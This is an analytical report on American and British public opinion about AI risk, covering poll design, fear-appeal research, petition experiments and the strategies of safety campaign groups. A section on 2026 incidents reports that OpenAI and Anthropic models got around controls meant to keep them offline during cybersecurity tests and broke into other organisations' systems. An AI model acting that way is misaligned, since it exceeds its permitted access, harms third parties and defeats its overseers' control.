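The psychologist Elke Weber suggested people have a "finite pool of worry": when one worry grows, others shrink. On this view, a voter who can't pay the rent has little worry left for AI. Most of the evidence concerns climate change. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies in which concern about the climate seemed to fall in Britain and the United States after the 2008 financial crisis, as Weber's idea predicts.

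The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test of the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, and the results gave it little support. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. The average rating of its seriousness for their own families, the fourth measure, fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. During the lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

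Attention to climate change did fall. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following months. Sisco and colleagues, whose work Błaszczyk and Dyczek review, found much the same in several countries and proposed that people have a finite pool of attention rather than of worry. Neither result is conclusive. Evensen's team asked people how serious climate change was, which isn't quite the same as how much it worried them, and school strikes and Australian wildfires may have pushed concern up while the pandemic pushed it down. Other studies did find less worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that pressing daily problems may dilute anxiety about the climate, especially among people in hardship.

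Public opinion about AI fits a limit on attention better than a limit on worry. Most Americans say they are concerned about AI when an interviewer raises it, so other problems have not used up their capacity to worry about it. But when a pollster asks them to name the country's top issues, they have to choose between AI and everything else on their minds, such as this month's bills.

### Belief without conviction, and resignation

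Some of the 27% may not really expect extinction. People lose nothing by telling a pollster that something is likely, and the political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many survey answers come from people who have hardly thought about the question.

In 2011, a team of economists led by Ned Augenblick tested whether followers of Harold Camping, a preacher who had predicted that the world would end on May 21, really believed it. The team offered them $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, payable after that date, and almost all of them took the $5. Voters who call extinction from AI likely would presumably wait for the $500, but this wouldn't prove them insincere, because the poll didn't ask when they expected it. Someone who thinks the danger is 40 years away has good reason to wait for the larger sum, and some reason to put more immediate problems, such as paying the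 rent, first.

Jain argues instead that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. In the AI poll, voters opposed a ban on automation for most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI. This fits Jain's argument, though the manufacturing result may also reflect American arguments about factory robots that began long before chatbots existed.

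People might also rank AI low because they think nothing can stop it. In Bryson Gillette's poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI. Yet nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it was safe. Resignation evidently doesn't prevent people from backing a policy in a poll, but it could still discourage them from giving that policy their time or vote.

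### Why warnings add little to policy support

Support for rules on AI needs separate treatment because it is already high. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. 9% opposed the standards.

When support is already this high, a message can't raise it much, which is known as a ceiling effect. Even a message that persuaded everyone could add only 14 points to 86%. An ordinary message will also look weaker than it is. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve and a warning shifts everyone by 0.2 standard deviations. Support for a policy that divides people evenly would rise from 50% to 58%, but support for the safety standards would rise only from 86% to 90%. An experiment with 300 people per group would usually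 fail to detect the second change. This may partly explain why the mock news article tested in 2024 changed people's expectations of AI far more than their support for regulating it.

People can support AI safety rules without fearing a catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August whose members gave continuous reactions to scripted messages about AI risk. They backed six measures, including a "kill switch", compulsory incident reports and tighter export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to represent the country, but the result suggests that campaigners can win support for safety rules without first convincing people that AI could cause extinction.

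Some of the support may be shallow. In AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, a statement presented without any counterargument. On another question, 59% supported government testing of AI models for national-security risks after reading critics' objection that this could slow development and give the government too much influence over companies. The two policies differ, so the objection may not explain the whole gap, but it is easier to agree with a sensible-sounding statement when no drawbacks are mentioned.

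However, majorities support AI regulation even after considering objections to it. In 2025 the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults, who were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation. When Gallup asked people to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI as quickly as possible, 9% chose speed. Among Democrats, 88% chose to keep the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

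### How the alternative changes the answer

A majority of poll respondents can favor or reject a ban on more powerful AI, depending on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute gave the same 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two options.

| First option | Chose it | Second option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | 66% | Ban on more powerful AI | 21% |
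| Ban on more powerful AI | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| No local data centres | 57% | Data centres with no AI rules | 21% |
| No local data centres | 38% | Data centres with AI rules | 47% |

Among voters, 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to standards, so campaigners for and against a ban could each truthfully cite a different level of support. At least 42% preferred a ban to no regulation but not to standards. These voters seem to want some protection and to accept a ban if nothing milder is available. This may also explain why nearly two-thirds of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll supported a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

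The word "ban" is only part of the difference. The AI Policy Institute's ban was temporary, lasting until research proved more powerful systems safe, and its description named no particular danger. The description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, which would make almost any policy sound attractive. The "no regulation" option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people would defend.

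Specific rules can also be more popular than regulation in general. In the focus groups, Engagious found that conservatives accepted government action grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Solution aversion would make such people doubt the danger too, but Engagious didn't test for that in the focus groups.

Outside the United States, the design of regulation matters less to people than these swings might suggest. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.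 These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, compared with about 44% for those that put innovation first. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It appeared for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and in every country except China, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. Countries differed more on whether rules should be national or international. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules.

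People also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even proposals with less popular features, such as putting innovation first or leaving companies in charge, averaged above the midpoint. But every proposal was a form of regulation and none was a ban, so the experiment measured preferences among acceptable options. The AI Policy Institute's largest swings, by contrast, came from adding or removing an option that most voters disliked.

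Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw more risk in AI had a stronger preference for safety. A warning that raised perceived risk might therefore affect which rules people want, even where it can't increase the number of people who want rules. But this finding is a correlation, so it can't establish that a warning would have that effect.

### Fear with and without a remedy

Campaigners often suspect that people will stop paying attention if a message frightens them without giving them anything to do. The best-known version of this idea is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992 to explain fear appeals (messages that use fear to persuade). In the model, a person who hears a warning first considers whether the danger is serious and likely to affect her. If not, she ignores the warning. If so, she becomes afraid and considers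 efficacy, which is whether the recommended action would work and whether she could take it.

In Witte's model, a smoker who believes that quitting would save her life, and that she can do it, will try to quit. Witte called this danger control. If she believes instead that the damage is done, or that she could never quit, she will try to manage her fear. She may throw away a leaflet about smoking or decide that the doctors are exaggerating, which is fear control. The model would explain why someone might call extinction from AI likely and then give it no further thought.

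There is more evidence for the model's prediction that fear appeals work when they tell people how to deal with the danger than for its prediction that they backfire when they don't. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means a random person who had seen one would outscore a random person who hadn't about 58% of the time. Messages that also told people how to deal with the danger worked about twice as well as those that didn't. Those without this advice still worked on average, and the paper found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

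Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reached a stricter conclusion in 2013, that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured actual behaviour. Few experiments met those conditions, so the finding is less secure, but much of the evidence in the larger analysis concerns what people thought or intended rather than what they did.

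Most of this research is about health, where people can often remove the danger to themselves, for example by making a medical appointment. No one can prevent an AI catastrophe alone. Efficacy against AI risk depends on whether other people will act too and whether governments can control companies, and many Americans are doubtful. Blue Rose Research found that 79% worried that the government had no plan for industries that AI might displace. Some liberals in Engagious's focus groups expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Some conservative men thought that nothing would hold China back if the United States restrained itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

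*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on AI governance, argues from the history of regulation that people don't have to understand a technology to believe in its oversight. The successful cases depended on visible harm and credible tools for controlling it. If that holds for AI, a page on how inspectors would test a dangerous model might strengthen a reader's sense of efficacy more than a page on how the model works.

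One experiment has directly tested appeals to fear and hope about AI. A master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to be in a control group. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. The first focused on the danger, the second emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

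The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Readers found this article less credible than the others, which offset some of its effect. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did.

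The articles ranked in a different order on support for regulation. All three raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article. Those readers were more likely to think that regulation would work, which seems to explain part of the difference. But the differences among the three articles were small enough that they could be due to chance, and people who felt more fear supported regulation more, whichever article they had read. The experiment is therefore better evidence for adding a remedy to a warning than for replacing fear with hope.

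Even that conclusion is tentative, because the student assigned the articles at random but could not assign belief in regulation, so people who already trusted regulators may have reacted differently to the same text. She also used only one article for each mood, and has said she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Both the frightening and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intention to read or talk about AI risk, but she did not check whether people later did either.

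### Intentions and signatures

People do much less than they say they will. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The gap was far wider in Battiston and colleagues' experiment on political messages, where about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on AI and about 3% signed one.

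Part of that gap came from the survey's design. Midway through, participants said which petition they would sign, but the polling company did not allow the link to appear until the end, when many probably wanted to finish. Signing also meant going to another website and making their support public. Still, 3% is not negligible for a petition. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the US population would produce 6.8 million signatures, although most Americans will never be shown the link by a researcher.

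A larger experiment suggests that the messages that change people's minds may not be the ones that persuade them to sign a petition. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults for two studies. An AI system spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. The control group talked to an AI about a non-political subject. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

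In the second study, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised them by 23.7. Where participants said they had learned more, their attitudes had changed more, but they were no more likely to have signed.

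Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. With only eight strategies, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the two effects may still be related. Presenting facts also worked, since even the least effective strategy raised signing by 16 points, which is large by the standards of research on petitions. A report about AI also gives its readers facts, but it can't answer their doubts and usually doesn't end by asking them to sign something on the spot.

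The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased petition signing mostly among people who already did. If the same is true of AI, the 86% of Americans who support safety standards are the people most likely to act, and they may not need more evidence of danger. But Hackenburg's participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and signing a petition takes only a minute or two, considerably less effort than voting on the issue or spending an evening campaigning for it.

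## Whether real incidents moved opinion in 2026

A forecast is a warning about something that has not happened. In the summer of 2026, campaigners gained real incidents to talk about when two AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Focus group members were alarmed when they heard the story, but polls provide much less evidence that the incidents changed national opinion.

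### Focusing events and warning shots

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event." John Kingdon popularized the term in a 1984 book about how subjects get onto a government's agenda. Thomas Birkland later defined it more narrowly, roughly as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. One example is the grounding of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in 1989. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills, and it passed a law the year after the grounding.

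A real incident could well persuade people who were not persuaded by a forecast. It gives them an example to remember, and it is better evidence, because a company will rarely claim falsely that its own product broke into someone else's computers.

Kingdon doubted, though, that events achieve much alone. He thought they mostly strengthened a worry people already had. Their effects can also fade. American support for stricter gun laws jumped after the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, but about half the gain disappeared within a year. The theory is also mainly about what governments pay attention to, so a focusing event could change what lawmakers discuss without changing many people's survey answers.

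In AI safety, a "warning shot" is an event that reveals a danger, usually by doing some lesser harm, while there is still time to prevent something worse. Writers on the subject have proposed several conditions for one to work. It has to be vivid and sudden enough to make an impression, and it has to surprise people, because an event they fully expected gives them no reason to change their minds. They also have to blame AI for it and want less AI development as a result, but a cyberattack by an AI system might instead persuade a government to buy AI for its defence. Finally, somebody needs to have a workable policy ready. COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent, since it killed millions of people and governments have still done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic.

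### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several of the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests in which the company had wrongly told the models they had no internet access.

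OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The incident meets some of the proposed conditions better than others. AI was clearly responsible, because the companies said so themselves, and campaigners already had safety standards to propose. But the models mostly obtained passwords and data, which the public had no reason to notice, so the incidents were much less vivid than an oil spill.

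The lesson of these incidents was not obvious either. OpenAI described its models' actions as misaligned. Anthropic at first considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it judged the behaviour misaligned and arranged for the evaluator METR to investigate independently. Someone who had read only Anthropic's July account might reasonably have concluded that companies should seal their test environments better, a much milder lesson than campaigners would draw.

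### What changed between two rounds of focus groups

The best evidence that the Hugging Face story could persuade people comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. Each round included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The script started with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to the future dangers of people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and of AI threatening humanity by itself. It ended with six safeguards. The firm expected that agreeing with people about present problems would earn enough credibility to raise the larger dangers.

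In the July round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies building AI, had warned about it. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of what happened at Hugging Face and why it was worrying. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the new script worked with men and women on both sides. Participants in July had treated the future dangers as conjecture, but those in August found them plausible. Most of the August participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

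The July participants had already backed all six safeguards, so Engagious did not need the story to win support for them. The six were the off switch, incident reports and export controls described earlier, plus safety testing by the Department of Energy, freedom for states to pass their own laws if Congress did nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. The story might still have made people care more about getting such measures passed, but Engagious does not report whether it did.

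The size of the effect is also unknown, because Engagious does not report the number of participants or their scores. Focus groups are usually small, and participants hear one another, so a few horrified people can influence the rest. The firm also did not randomly assign participants to scripts, so some of the change could be due to differences between the July and August participants, or to news they had seen in between.

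The firm changed other parts of the script too. The claim that AI is making people dumber had done badly because users didn't think it applied to them, so the firm replaced it with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek* in response. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger seem fictional, but the comparison doesn't seem to have hurt in these groups. Perhaps admitting the resemblance answered an objection that participants would otherwise have kept to themselves. If so, the admission explains some of the effect that Engagious attributes to the incident.

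A more serious problem is that the August script replaced Musk, Altman and Amodei with the Hugging Face incident. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so conservatives may have reacted better in August partly because the script no longer asked them to trust these men. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could randomly assign people to four versions of the script: one with the executives, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither. If the version with neither did nearly as well as the version with the incident, removing the executives would explain most of the improvement.

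Engagious tested an opposing script, but it promised miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe much of it. A company defending itself would more likely point out that the models were running in a test with reduced safeguards. The groups therefore can't show how persuasive the story would remain after a competent reply.

### Polls before and after

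If most people in the August groups had not heard of Hugging Face three to four weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, most Americans may not have either. This is only weak evidence, because the participants were not a representative sample. But an incident cannot directly change the views of people who don't know about it, and under Birkland's definition the public must find out at once.

By September, pollsters were reporting more alarm. YouGov described concern as rising quickly, and Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gave the results of the AP-NORC poll in October. A single figure can't show whether concern rose after the summer's events. That requires an earlier answer to the same question, and comparisons between different pollsters can suggest opposite trends. In January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial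 Intelligence* (2026), a Fox News poll found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71%. AP-NORC's 64% is five points above the Fox figure but seven below YouGov's.

The cleanest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked in March and again in September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 55% expected more harm, and in September 53% did. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points, so the share expecting more harm is unlikely to have risen by more than about three points.

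That result counts against a large shift in general opinion, but the question isn't well suited to detecting the effect of the incidents. A person could be appalled that an AI system broke into another company's computers and still expect it to make no difference to her daily life. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would have been a better test, but the university published no earlier figure for comparison.

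In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier and the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos started asking in March (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). Each poll had a margin of error of three points, so the monthly rise could easily be due to chance. Both polls also came after the July disclosures, so comparing them can't show whether the disclosures changed opinion.

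Americans had already become more negative about AI before the incidents. The share telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar rise on a question about AI's effect on society, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Semafor had reported Gallup's result by July 29, too soon for the incidents to explain much of it. Gallup's figure had been 40% in 2023, so the rise only returned it to about its level three years earlier.

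King's College London (2026) found a slower change in Britain, where the share of adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

National averages can also hide movements in opposite directions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that this worry rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. Rutgers University found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46%, almost the same as in late 2024, but had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The share of Americans who said AI made them angry had meanwhile risen by more than half.

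| Repeated question | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers University) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (July–August 2026) |
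| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| More risks than benefits, UK (King's College London) | 48% (October 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |

The YouGov figures don't fit well with the focus groups, in which the Hugging Face story convinced conservatives as well as liberals. If the story had affected the whole country the same way, conservatives should have become more concerned. They may have grown less worried after 2023 before the incidents raised their concern to its earlier level, and two polls three years apart can't rule that out. The simpler explanation is that few conservatives heard the story the way Engagious presented it.

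*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and attributes this finding to the Seismic Foundation. The fall remains unconfirmed. When the foundation announced *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), its survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, it described concern about AI as close to breaking into the mainstream. That would be an odd description if worry about loss of control had just halved, though general concern about AI is different from concern about control. Without results from the same question asked at two different times, the reported fall should not be treated as evidence that opinion changed.

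### Other things that happened

Even a clear rise in concern after July would have had several possible causes, most obviously worry about jobs. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share of employed people worried about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024. These changes came before the incidents and coincided with the rise in general negativity about AI, so they are a better candidate than the incidents for explaining that rise.

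Data centres are another possible cause of the change in opinion. In March, 65% of Americans opposed having one built in their community, and most opponents cited the cost of electricity. By October, data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, according to the Associated Press. The campaign also gave voters a partisan reason to take a view on AI. President Trump had argued against slowing its development, and 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling it. A Democrat who became more worried about AI in September may have been reacting to the president rather than to an incident.

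The effect of the incidents on opinion is hardest to separate from the effect of a new set of warnings. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. On September 12, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The Reuters and YouGov polls followed about a week later. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. YouGov presented its British results as a response to a week of warnings in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

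If these warnings raised concern, the theory that events raise concern when forecasts fail to would need some revision. The timing of the Reuters polls fits the warnings slightly better than the incidents, because the August poll came after the incidents were disclosed and before the executives spoke. But the rise was small enough to be chance, and news of the incidents was still spreading. The executives' call for a slowdown was more plainly against their interests than the warnings Engagious cited in July, so people who had ignored those warnings might reasonably believe this call.

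The incidents may have prompted the warnings. OpenAI had already written in its August report that preventing more incidents would mean "pacing capabilities when needed". If so, the incidents could have influenced the public indirectly, by alarming executives whose statements reached far more people than the original disclosures. This would be expected under Kingdon's account, in which events have their effect through people who already have some influence over the agenda. No poll can confirm it because none asked people why their views had changed.

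The Rutgers University survey could help separate the effect of the disclosures from that of later events. It covered 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1. If the interviews were spread evenly, about 2,900 people answered before OpenAI's announcement on July 21 and 2,200 after. Comparing the two groups could detect a change of three or four points in worry that occurred weeks before the executives' calls. People who answer a survey late may differ from those who answer early, and most of the later group had probably heard nothing about Hugging Face. But both groups came from the same panel and answered the same questions, and the election campaign is unlikely to have changed much in four weeks.

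## What the findings mean for safety advocates

Safety advocates disagree about how to respond when warnings do so little to raise public concern. Some now talk about jobs and children first. Others think past warnings were too timid and want to say outright that AI could kill everyone. Some use real incidents to connect present harms to future ones, and some focus mostly on legislators instead of the public.

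### Starting with harms people already see

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose employers include the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, want campaigners to start with jobs and children. They argue that when voters rank an issue low, officials and lobbyists mostly settle it among themselves. Trippenbach's group expects anger about several separate harms to add up to "policy demand", much as worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security merged into a single environmental agenda.

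Their main example is the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. A government that wanted to prevent such deaths might make companies test models before release, allow independent audits, accept liability and protect whistleblowers. These measures would also help against misaligned systems. But the government might only set a minimum age for chatbots, and parents might be satisfied with that. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and add that companies could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

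The case for opening with nearer harms is fairly good, since extinction came last in both the message test and the British trial of willingness to act. The case for then widening to larger risks rests mostly on the environmental analogy. The two kinds of safety rule also overlap less than they seem to. An inspector can find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm by talking to it, but needs other tools and much deeper access to find out whether a model would copy itself to another computer. A child-safety law might create the legal power to demand tests, but the tests needed for risks like self-copying might still have to be developed.

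### Saying plainly that everyone could die

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Legislators usually compromise, and MIRI expects a compromise to be too weak to save anyone. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argues that legislators will pass a strong enough law only if they understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their own children. It adds that plenty of organisations already offer a milder message, and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them.

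MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that delivery also matters, because listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. This is plausible, but most experiments on AI warnings used written texts, which can't test it. Treating a disputed claim as obvious may also make doubtful listeners feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid.

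MIRI's biggest effort so far is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reports that millions of people watched interviews with its authors and that members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking, though the effect on their actions "remains to be seen". These claims come from a fundraising appeal, and AI itself improved greatly over the same period, so they are weak evidence that the book changed policy.

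Messages about extinction do poorly in tests, which is a problem for this strategy, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Those tests measure the average reader's response. A message that bored 95 people and led five to devote their careers to the cause would do badly in the test but might still be worth sending. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that warnings of extinction moved many current safety advocates to act. They conclude that such people are unusual, but a campaign for a drastic law may need them.

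### From a real incident to specific rules

A campaigner can also cover present and future harms in one conversation. She can start with a harm the listener already accepts, then describe a real incident, explain what a more capable system might do, and ask for a specific law. Engagious used roughly this order in its August focus groups, with the Hugging Face break-in as the incident. Its other changes to the script may explain part of the success.

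*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supports this with the history of California's privacy law. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, campaigners in California had a privacy measure ready for the ballot. Legislators passed their own law within a week to keep the stricter measure off the ballot, and the essay counts about twenty states that have since copied that law. The scandal created the opportunity, but the campaigners could use it because they had already written a proposal and had a deadline that put pressure on legislators.

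PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a global pause in AI development, is preparing for a future incident by seeking volunteers who will be ready to contact every major British newspaper, so that coverage mentions a pause. But waiting for incidents has drawbacks. The break-ins disclosed in July 2026 barely affected national polls, and campaigners who need incidents are tempted to exaggerate small ones.

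### Briefing legislators

The campaign group ControlAI asks politicians one at a time to sign a short statement. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want a global priority on reducing the risk of extinction, warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national security, and call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls showing a draft to several British MPs and staff, who all said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

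*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that 125 politicians supported ControlAI's campaign by May, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Reaching 125 took about three staff 16 months, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similar approach, needed five and a half years to win 246 supporters. The writers declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

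These signatures show that the word "extinction" doesn't put every politician off, but not that it helped, because ControlAI never tried a version of the statement without it. Signatories also attribute the claim about extinction to other people, praise specialised AI and ask the government to keep a promise it had already made, so a peer who thought extinction far-fetched could sign without much discomfort. The politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than those who didn't.

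Briefings have an advantage over leaflets because the campaigner can answer each person's doubts, as the AI did in its successful conversations with conspiracy believers. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what he or she could do about the problem. García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier, which fits the finding that frightening messages work better when they include a remedy.

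ControlAI has since expanded abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices. In Britain, its supporters secured two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in July that the idea was gaining support among politicians in London.

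ControlAI's campaign has mostly reached backbenchers, who don't run the government. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers, while ControlAI had about one. It is also unclear whether a campaign can turn signatures into law without the public. British citizens sent about 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, but these produced only an estimated five to ten of the signatures. By contrast, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008.

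### Aims and deadlines

Much of the disagreement between these groups is about what would count as success. Eliezer Yudkowsky called anything short of a treaty that shuts AI down "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says that, of several possible policies, only a global halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues would count a law on testing and audits as real progress.

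The right message depends on the policy an advocate wants. Most American voters already prefer mandatory standards to a ban, so advocates of standards mainly need to raise the issue's priority, while advocates of a halt have to change what people believe about the danger. Public pressure over jobs or children would also have to be much stronger to produce a treaty than a testing law.

The time available matters just as much. The Online Safety Act passed in 2023, six years after Molly Russell died. PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months, and one of its hopeful scenarios is a march of a million people. At that rate, growing from the 300 who marched in February 2026 to a million would take nearly seven years, though PauseAI UK expects a catastrophe to speed things up. A commenter doubts that the growth is exponential and points out that about half of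 those 300 came with another group, Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms.

Advocates who agree about every experiment could still choose different strategies if they expect dangerous AI at different times. Someone who expects it within three years has good reason to go straight to legislators, even though this has not yet produced a law, while someone who expects it in twenty years has time to build public support through smaller victories.

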